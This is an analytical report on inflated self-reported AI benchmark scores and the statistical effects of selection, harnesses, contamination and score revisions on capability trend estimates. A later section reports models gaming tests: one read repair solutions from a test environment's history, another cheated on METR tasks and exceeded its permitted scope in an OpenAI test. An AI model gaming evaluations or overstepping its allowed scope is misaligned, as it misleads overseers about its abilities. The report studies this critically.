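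The same problem occurs in ocean temperature records. *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations* describes a cold spell in global records between about 1900 and 1930 that known causes cannot explain. Ships from different countries reported different average temperatures, and each country's share of the measurements changed quickly in those years. The standard corrections could not capture these changes because they use global weights that vary smoothly over time.

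*Assessing Recent Warming Using Instrumentally Homogenous Sea Surface Temperature Records* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues) avoided the problem for recent decades by building separate records from buoys, satellites and floats. Compared with these, three of the usual composite records were too cool, an old American one markedly and a British and a Japanese one by a smaller amount.

AI scores from two sources can differ by much more than 5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) gives a top self-reported score of 80.0%, while the best result in independent runs by the company Scale is roughly 59 to 61%. These are the best scores from each source, not scores for the same model, so part of the gap comes from differences between models. Joining the two sources into one series would add a jump of about 20 points, which the review's chart avoids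 by plotting Scale's results as separate points.

### Why the frontier favours inflated scores

An inflated score is more likely than an accurate one to set a record and enter the frontier series. Suppose two equally good companies take turns releasing models, with one release every three months, while true scores rise by 10 points a year. One company then starts adding 5 points to its scores. True scores rise by only 2.5 points between releases, so the other company's models no longer set records, and every new entry in the frontier series is an inflated score.

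If one company starts inflating its scores by 5 points halfway through a four-year period, the frontier slope is about 1.8 points a year too high. The slope of a line through all models is about 0.9 points a year too high, because half of the later scores are accurate. Once the inflating company holds every record, the frontier stays 5 points too high, which doesn't affect growth measured from then on.

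Chance alone has a similar effect. Suppose N models are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The expected excess of the best score over the true one is E(N) standard deviations, and by the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

E(N) = N × ∫ x × Φ(x)^(N−1) × φ(x) dx

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* gives an excess of 0.85 standard deviations for N = 3, and a table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.00 for N = 27.

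If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score among three equally capable models will be 2.5 points too high on average, and the highest among ten will be 4.6 points too high. If the number of companies competing closely for the record grew from three to ten over four years, the estimated frontier trend would be about half a point a year too steep, even if no company inflated its scores. If the number of competitors and the noise stayed the same, the excess would be constant and the estimated growth rate would be correct.

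Faster progress weakens this selection, because a much better model will set a record regardless of luck. Suppose the scores of the current record holder and a new model each have noise of 3 points. If the new model sets a record, its score is too high by an average of 1.4 points when it is truly 1 point better, but only 0.3 points when it is truly 6 points better.

Many small leads can't be distinguished from luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs the lead was not statistically significant, even before correcting for selection. Most successive record holders are further apart than leaderboard neighbours, but a frontier series that includes every new record, however narrow, will contain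 some models that were merely lucky.

### Private tries and unpublished results

A developer can make the same selection before anything is public, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Chatbot Arena is an independent evaluator, but developers could choose which of its results to publish, so independent measurement did not protect against this bias.

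Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, and a developer could have published the higher score. The paper's simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect, because it puts the gain from testing 10 versions at about 100 points in one place and the gain from testing 20 versions at about 50 points in another.

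Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so choosing the highest score inflates the result less. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is √(1 − ρ) × E(N) standard deviations. For 27 versions and noise of 3 points, the expected excess is 6.0 points with no correlation, 4.4 points with a correlation of 0.46 and 1.9 points with one of 0.90.

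Yang and Chen measured both of these correlations in a single family of models they trained from the same base model. The correlation was 0.90 across all questions pooled together, but only 0.46 for the average over benchmarks, which is the score used in the ranking. They used two benchmarks, and the smaller one, a set of 1,319 mathematics problems, contributed 91% of the chance variation in the average. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, instead of single questions, as the randomly sampled units. In their test of whether a lead over a rival is significant, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on the assumed correlation.

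Only part of the highest-scoring version's advantage is inflation, because some versions really are better. If true quality varies between versions as much as the noise does, half of the expected advantage is real. With 10 versions and a standard deviation of 3 points for both true quality and noise, the highest-scoring version is expected to score 6.5 points above the average version and to be truly better by about 3.3. This real half should count toward the trend only if the developer releases the version it tested, and Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee this.

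Leaving out poor results raises the average in a similar way. If a developer publishes a score only when the noise is positive, the published scores are too high by 0.80 standard deviations on average, nearly as much as when it publishes the best of three tries.

Choosing which benchmarks to report also has this effect, as Chan suspected in the case of GPT-4o. If a developer published the best six of ten results, their average would be 0.6 standard deviations above the average of all ten. The standard deviation here measures how much the model's performance varies between benchmarks of equal difficulty.

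Statisticians call the general issue the file-drawer problem, because researchers often leave studies that found nothing in a drawer. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed calculating how many such studies it would take to overturn a published finding. Yang and Chen adapted the idea to leaderboards and calculated how many hidden versions a developer could have tested before its model's lead stopped being statistically significant. One third-placed model's lead was no longer significant if its developer had tested three or more versions. Another lead, of about three standard errors, remained significant under all the adjustments they showed. Their method doesn't estimate how many versions a developer actually tested.

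Reporting the best of several versions changes the growth rate only if this selection becomes stronger or weaker over time. A developer that always tests ten versions inflates its scores by a constant amount. If the whole industry went from testing one version to testing 27 unrelated ones over two years, and noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the inflation would grow by 6 points, or 3 points a year. Later increases would add less, since going from 3 versions to 10 adds 0.69 standard deviations and going from 10 to 27 adds only 0.46.

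### The largest possible slope error

An analyst rarely knows the pattern of the bias but may know how large it could be. Bound and colleagues argue that standard methods can often put bounds on the bias from measurement error even when they can't remove it. This is easy to do for a trend line.

Suppose the inflation of every score lies somewhere between 0 and B points. In the least-squares formula, each score has a weight proportional to the distance of its date from the average date. The weights are negative before that date and positive after it. The slope is therefore most exaggerated if every score before the midpoint has no inflation and every score after it has the full B points. That is a step of size B at p = ½, so with evenly spread dates:

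largest slope error = 1.5 × B / T

If results are instead fully inflated at first and not inflated later, the slope is too low by the same amount. If inflation rises steadily from 0 to B, the error is B/T, two thirds of the maximum. The maximum error depends only on the range of the bias, so it is the same whether inflation varies between 20 and 25 points or between 0 and 5.

The same limit applies to a time horizon if B is measured in doublings. For example, if developers overstate the time horizon by a factor that varies between one and two, the overstatement has a range of one doubling.

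| Length of series | Largest slope error if inflation varies by 5 points | Possible readings of a true 4-month doubling time if overstatement varies by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 points a year | 2.7 to 8 months |
| 2 years | 3.75 points a year | 3.2 to 5.3 months |
| 5 years | 1.5 points a year | 3.6 to 4.4 months |
| 10 years | 0.75 points a year | 3.8 to 4.2 months |

The factor of 1.5 applies when many models are released at even intervals. For three evenly spaced models, the limit is B/T. The limit can be higher if releases cluster in the middle of the period. For instance, it is 2B/T when the release rate rises steadily to a peak at the midpoint and then falls again.

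The maximum bias from uneven reporting can exceed the uncertainty that analysts normally report. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the straight-line model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. If overstatement could vary by a factor of two over a two-year series, bias alone could produce an estimate anywhere from 3.4 to 5.9 months when the true value is 4.3.

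Long trends are therefore more reliable than claims about a recent acceleration, which depend on short periods. But the limit can also show that bias is unlikely to explain a particular acceleration. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, or 1.9 doublings a year, and 89 days since 2024, or 4.1 doublings a year. For bias to explain the whole difference within about two years, the overstatement would have to vary by about three doublings, or a factor of eight.

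Less bias is needed to produce the acceleration in the capability index. Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to real data and found a break in April 2024, after which growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If we fit a separate line to the year and a half or so after the break, and assume models are evenly spread over that period, a step of 0.34 units in the bias could produce the entire increase. That is about 60% of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the bias drifted steadily instead, it would have to grow by 0.5 units. To shift the index this much, the bias would have to affect most of a model's benchmarks at once.

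Early warnings of faster growth are far more sensitive to uneven reporting. In their artificial data, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months after it began. At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year, a bias that varied by only 0.09 units could make the growth rate appear to double over three months. That variation is less than half the gap between the best and tenth-best models in their data.

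## What inflates reported scores, and does the inflation grow over time?

The limits just given hold whatever causes the inflation, but how close real inflation comes to them depends on how its causes have changed over the years. Researchers have measured most of these causes only once and very few at two dates, so arguments for or against drift often rely on reasoning about how a cause works.

### Harness and computing budget

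In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its new model o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Other companies' models and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI tested o3 in April 2025 and found a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, pointed out that both the model and the test could have changed in between. OpenAI had used a prerelease version of o3, and FrontierMath now had a different number of problems.

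Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power per problem, or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch AI's 290. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's run and can't tell which reason is right. There was a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI claimed that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI got 11%.

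The two gaps are 1.1 and 1.3 logits. If OpenAI used equally generous settings for both models, its inflation was roughly constant in those months. A chart of FrontierMath records would still have been wrong, because its earlier scores did not come from OpenAI. An analyst who trusted OpenAI's figure would have marked 25% as reached in December 2024, but in Epoch AI's April 2025 tests, the best model, o4-mini, scored only 15% to 19%.

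OpenAI had also paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A developer with access to the problems could train on them, but none of Epoch AI's three explanations for the gap involves such training.

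A more recent case is clearer, because one organisation ran the same model under two harnesses and published everything. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to keep as it plays. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. These are the results by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

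| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of effort moves the score by 45 points under the Standard harness and by 3 under the other. The higher scores also cost less, with the 99.9% run at about $19,000 and the 62.7% run at about $26,000, so spending more on computing power does not explain them.

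Neither number is false, but measuring a trend requires using the same harness for every score. The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW made this comparison in its coverage and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points. The mixed comparison gives 92 points, which overstates the gain by two thirds.

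Before the launch, OpenAI had argued that the neutral harness was the one giving wrong results. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI employees explained that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They consider the higher score more realistic because ChatGPT works this way. That is a fair argument about the level of the score, but for the growth rate it only matters that analysts use the same settings for old and new models.

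These two cases allow a rough check on whether the effect of a harness is constant. At maximum effort, the provider's features added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's, multiplying the scores by 2.9 and 1.6 respectively. The effect therefore grew from Sol to Astra in points but shrank as a multiple. The check is rough because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize ran Astra on a partly secret set.

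The inflation from harnesses could grow or shrink over time. OpenAI trains its models with the memory features it uses in its products, and the more closely a developer fits a model to its own harness, the more the model's score drops in a neutral one. On the other hand, Epoch AI found in a newsletter post that the harness matters most for weaker models, which suggests that the effect shrinks as models improve. Harness effects are also largest on agentic benchmarks, and developers highlighted more of these during 2025, so the average effect would have risen even if the effect on each benchmark had stayed the same.

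A larger computing budget raises scores more predictably. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to a statement by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). The increase is 0.81 logits over 7.4 doublings of the budget, or 0.11 logits per doubling. At that rate, if a developer always uses ten times as much computing as an outside tester, its scores are inflated by a constant 0.36 logits. The inflation grows or shrinks only if the ratio between their budgets changes.

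Outside evaluators do change their budgets. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) per FrontierMath problem, because newer models kept running into the old limit. Keeping that limit would have understated each new generation's ability by more than the last and made progress look too slow. Epoch AI reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models under the new limit. The higher limit probably makes little difference for older models that rarely reached the old one.

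Independent results can also be temporarily too low. When Epoch AI compared open models on GPQA Diamond, hosting companies served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Serving bugs like these usually disappear over time, so a reporting gap measured in the first days after a release may be too large and shrink later without any change in the developer's behaviour.

### Picking the best of several tries

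Even with a fixed harness, a developer can try several prompts and choose which result to report. The effect of prompt choice is easiest to see in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search or sort it. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text, and the usual leaderboard tests each model with only one instruction per task. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had three language models write about 40 plausible alternative instructions for each of 11 tasks, and ran six embedding models with every alternative. They checked where each published score fell among the scores from the alternatives.

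Most models' published scores were above the median. The standard deviation between prompts was typically 2% to 6% of the average score, or 1.4 to 4.2 points for a model that averages 70%. If the scores are normally distributed, that model's best score from 40 prompts would be 3 to 9 points above its average. This agrees with Kostiuk and Enevoldsen's observation that trying a few prompts can add up to 10 points. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals kept their default ones.

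A developer's choice of prompt doesn't always raise the published score. On several tasks, the three BGE models had published scores well below what most prompts produced. These models came out in 2023, whereas Qwen3, whose published score on one search task is unusually high, came out in 2025. If developers chose prompts carelessly for older models and well for newer ones, published scores would overstate the rate of progress. But this is a guess from a few examples. The study covers only small open models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and doesn't compare them by date.

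Reasoning effort gives developers a similar choice for the large models that dominate frontier series. OpenAI's launch page for Astra includes the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The draft sent to journalists before launch gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published page gave 99.99%, close to the 99.9% that ARC Prize measured at high effort. The average over all six effort settings was 98.3%, so picking the highest score added 1.6 points.

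Inflation from reporting the best score across effort settings has probably grown. GPT-4o and earlier models had no effort setting, while Astra has six. If all six were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be 3.8 points too high on average. The real effect is smaller, because more effort usually produces better answers and customers can buy the setting that scored best. The number of settings can't keep growing for long, which limits how much more this inflation can grow.

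Testing whole versions of a model in private gives a developer still more choice over which results to report. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. That count covers one company in one period, and nobody has published a yearly count across the industry, so it is impossible to say whether the practice has grown. A related problem arises if the tested version is not the released one. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version. Meta denied it, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

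### Choosing what to publish, and changing it later

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

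How much the omission of poor results distorts a trend depends on how the analyst builds the trend. If it tracks the record score on one benchmark over time, leaving out a poor result changes nothing, because that result would not have set a record. In a capability index, the omission removes evidence that would have lowered the model's estimated capability. Omitting results from benchmarks that only one developer uses distorts the index little, because those benchmarks don't link the developer's models to other developers' models and so provide little information about who is ahead.

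Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used to evaluate its own model. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Baack and colleagues see a growing trend, because 52.8% of the 36 were published in 2025. The share among all 231 benchmarks was 28.1%. Developers' own benchmarks are therefore newer than average, but this could have been true in earlier years too. Testing whether developers now use their own benchmarks more often would require the same count for announcements from 2023 or 2024, and Baack and colleagues acknowledge that one year of data can't show broader trends.

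Leaving out part of a benchmark can also inflate a score, but only if the missing problems are harder than the rest. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. In the worst case, a model that solved 70% of those 477 problems would have failed the other 23, and its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

Published scores can change after the launch. OpenAI published its announcement of Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and then published it again. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that five metrics had changed by 5:20 p.m. Astra's reported rate of hallucinations (false statements) had dropped from 4.2% to 2%, and it later returned to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8%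 to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's reported lead therefore went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15.

Other changes made Astra look worse by comparison. Two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark, and Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said it might reverse the cybersecurity change, because the higher score came from an effort level that customers can't buy. It said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the harness and the run. The changes, it said, were meant to give the best estimate of how the models people can use perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are not unusual. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, noting that a company can rerun tests quickly and that higher scores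 help its marketing.

The revisions had little effect on the growth rate. The difference between Sol and Astra on the FrontierMath tier was 14.6 points in the first version, 17.1 in the second, and is now 14.6 again. But a database that copied the second version and was never rechecked would keep the larger figure. We can't tell from one launch whether revisions have become more common or more favourable to the developer, but the same comparison of archived pages would work for older launches.

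### Practice on the test task

The best direct evidence that inflation grows over time comes from a training experiment in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The paper examined why newer language models outperform older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Newer models may be better built, or their developers may have known which benchmarks people use and included more training data resembling those tasks. Training on similar tasks differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any test questions, just as a student can work through practice papers without seeing the exam.

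They took more than 50 open base models (models that have had only their general training), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. For each benchmark they fitted a formula of this form:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computing power used in training, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above r. α is the gain per unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and about 17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

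They then trained every model further on the same task-related data, which excluded the test questions, and repeated the evaluation. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the advantage θ was no longer distinguishable from zero on either benchmark. If newer models had been better for reasons unrelated to the task, they should have stayed ahead after this training.

Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, support this explanation. Newer models had no clear advantage on the usual versions. They gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, but lost it after all the models had equal practice, so the newer models had apparently learned the format.

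This inflation changed enough over time to distort estimates of progress. By the step formula from the previous section, a 7-point increase halfway through a three-year series makes the slope 3.5 points a year too steep, and a 17-point increase makes it 8.5 points a year too steep. The inflation is a test bias, so it would not have shown up in the reporting gap.

Whether this counts as inflation is debatable. A model that has practised school mathematics is better at school mathematics, which benefits users who want that skill. The gain is misleading when an analyst treats MMLU or GSM8K as a sample of general ability. The experiment can't show that the drift has continued, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Once every developer trains thoroughly for a benchmark, more practice adds little. But the process can start again with each new benchmark, and the first models trained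 for it will then appear to make a leap.

### Is contamination accelerating?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) claims that contamination, which it calls "benchleaking", got sharply worse within a single month. To detect it, the researchers gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and reference answer, and none of this had been in the input.

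In a test of four base models on 20 benchmarks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake from the original, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. ERNIE's results are hard to explain unless it was trained on the test sets.

It is less clear how much this inflated the scores. The researchers recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 and 1.3. But this correction assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without the leak. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which can't be a realistic estimate of its programming ability.

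The same figures can be used to estimate inflation from only the questions that did not leak. ERNIE scored 91.2% on GSM8K, but 17.2% under the stricter method of marking leaked questions wrong. Since 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, it answered about 86% of those correctly (17.2 out of 19.9). This puts the inflation at about 5 points, compared with 74 by the stricter method. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it was about 1 point instead of 84. These lower estimates are probably too low, since a model may have memorised an answer without reciting the question word for word. The true inflation lies between the two estimates.

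The evidence for acceleration is much weaker than the evidence for contamination. The four base models come from four companies, so the gap between 9% and 96% is a difference between developers. To show a change over time, the researchers would have had to test earlier models from the same companies.

The researchers have one comparison of successive models, which repeats an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker. The original audit found that the agent Kimi K3.1 stated rules from a benchmark's hidden tests, which it had not been given, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor K3 never did. In the repeat, which covered 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on nine tasks and K3 on one. If the two models were equally likely to do this, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This is good evidence of an increase from one model to the next in a single family,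 but showing that the increase is accelerating would take measurements from at least three dates.

The researchers also found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and K3.1 Pro scored 13 and 16 points lower on altered versions of familiar programming tasks. The comparison included no older models, so we can't tell whether such losses have grown. Some of the altered tasks may also simply be harder.

The leaks are concentrated in old benchmarks. None of the four models reproduced a significant share of the newer MMLU-Pro or SuperGPQA, and only ERNIE reproduced anything from GPQA (35% of its main set). This suggests that contamination grows with a benchmark's age, because copies of its questions accumulate on the internet. If so, an analyst who follows one benchmark for many years would see inflation increase, while one who keeps switching to new benchmarks would not.

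### Models that exploit the scoring

Some models raise their scores by exploiting a flaw in the test. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the test environment contained the software's full version history, including the later repairs, and the model read the solutions there.

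The largest known effect of this kind is in METR's June 2026 measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success, and 71 hours if it treats these runs another way. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are rough.

The 71-hour figure is 2.7 doublings above the 11.3-hour figure, and the 270-hour figure is 4.6 doublings above it. At one doubling every four months, the choice of rule moves Sol by 11 or 18 months along the trend. Both gaps are far larger than the factor of two assumed in the earlier table of possible doubling times.

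Cheating by one model can distort the trend estimated from a whole series. Suppose seven models come out four months apart and their true horizons double each time. If only the last model cheats, and this overstates its horizon by 4.6 doublings, the fitted doubling time falls from 4 months to 2.7. If the overstatement is 2.7 doublings, it falls to 3.1 months. METR avoids this by reviewing suspicious runs, but an analyst who relies on a developer's score usually doesn't know whether anyone looked for cheating or how they counted it.

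Inflation may not grow steadily, even though more capable models can find more loopholes. In OpenAI's latest test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible, Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, and exceeding a permitted scope is not the same as cheating on a benchmark. But if developers can train models not to cheat, the inflation may rise for one generation and vanish in the next. If a successor never cheated and had a horizon of 45 hours, its horizon would be four times Sol's by the strict count, but an analyst who had counted Sol's cheating as success would see the horizon fall to a sixth of its previous value.

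## How large is the gap between reported and independent scores, and is it uniform?

Published estimates of the average gap between self-reported and independent scores range from less than one percentage point, on a single multiple-choice test, to five points, across 15 benchmarks. Both figures are averages over models of different ages, so they show how much self-reported results might raise a trend line but not whether they change its slope.

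Few reported scores can be compared with independent ones. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found third-party evaluations in only eight. In 22, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. The same score can therefore appear in several reports even though only one party measured it.

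### Eight developers on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results for eight models. It chose each developer's best-performing model from those it had already tested.

| Model | Reported score | Independent score | Gap in points | Gap in logits | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | +0.09 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
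| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | +0.09 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | −0.01 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | +0.13 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | +0.04 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | +0.13 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | +0.02 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | −0.11 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

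The average gap is +0.7 points. Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that figure, the average gap over the seven self-reported results is +1.1 points. If scores rise 20 points a year, a constant gap of either size would make forecast dates two to three weeks too early.

Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error of Epoch's own score and found no significant difference for any model. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare and saw no sign that developers had raised their scores by letting a model answer many times and submitting the most common answer.

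This test is weak for a single model. A gap counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1. If all eight gaps had been 5 points, only those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 would have been significant.

The eight models together are more informative than any one alone. If the errors are independent across models, the average gap has a standard error of about 1 point and a 95% interval from −1.2 to +2.5 points. An average gap of 5 points on this benchmark would be hard to reconcile with these results.

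The standard errors are probably too large for this comparison. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, so chance variation between runs would contribute less than 1 point. The rest of the standard error mostly reflects the choice of the 198 questions. Developers use the same questions, so this part largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This would explain why none of the eight gaps exceeds one standard error. If the standard errors were right, that would happen only about 5% of the time. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out chance variation in the developer's own score.

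The choice of models matters more. The table uses Claude Opus 4.1 to represent Anthropic, so it leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a ten-point gap on the same benchmark. That gap would have been significant, and including it would raise the average to +1.7 points. Even on a benchmark where most developers' scores are close to the independent ones, the gap varies between models.

### A larger gap across 15 benchmarks

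Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), found a much larger gap. The website for Donahue's SPAR project, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), gives an average gap of +5.0 points over 194 matched pairs, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6.

Donahue started with scores from three databases. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, supplied 5,031 independent scores. LLM Stats, which collects developers' published figures, supplied 2,315, and Epoch AI supplied 353 of both kinds. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model grouped the different names that these databases use for the same model or benchmark. When its confidence in a match was below 0.85, it judged the match three more times, and Donahue accepted it only if all three answers agreed. A further check tested whether the two scores came from the same model variant, the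 same version of the benchmark and the same evaluation method. Most scores dropped out because only one database had a score for that model on that benchmark.

If Donahue treated the pairs as independent, the width of the interval implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Chance variation of 3 points in each of the two scores would produce a standard deviation of only about 4. The gap therefore differs greatly from pair to pair, either because developers inflate their scores by different amounts or because some pairs are not comparable.

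The usual gap may be much smaller than the average. The methods page gives the example of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has a self-reported score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and an independent score of 83.5%. SPAR calls this gap of 0.2 points "typical" of the average bias, but the average bias is 25 times as large. This may be a mistake. However, SPAR also describes the distribution of gaps as skewed to the right, so most gaps could be small while a few large ones raise the average. For instance, if four pairs in five had a gap of 0.2 points, the others would need an average gap of 24 points to produce the overall average. The standard deviation would then be about 10 points, close to the 11 implied by the interval.

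In that case, a forecaster who subtracted 5 points from every self-reported score would lower most scores far too much and a few far too little.

Large gaps are also the most likely to come from a bad match. If a developer reported a score with extended reasoning and the independent tester ran the model without it, the difference would look like inflation. SPAR reports that an audit of the project's methods identified 27 problems. It lists a bias towards reasoning variants among the most serious, along with rough conversion of scores to a common scale and arbitrary thresholds for outliers. This bias could raise or lower the average gap, depending on which score came from the reasoning variant.

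Developers rarely publish their test settings, so it is often hard to check whether evaluation methods match. Where the settings are missing, Donahue relies on the judgement of a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash.

The interval may be too narrow, because several pairs can come from one model and share a cause of inflation. If each model contributed four pairs whose gaps had a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, from roughly 2.9 to 7.1 points, which is still well above zero.

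Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The website's main page gives a p-value of 0.29 for this comparison, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13 from a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

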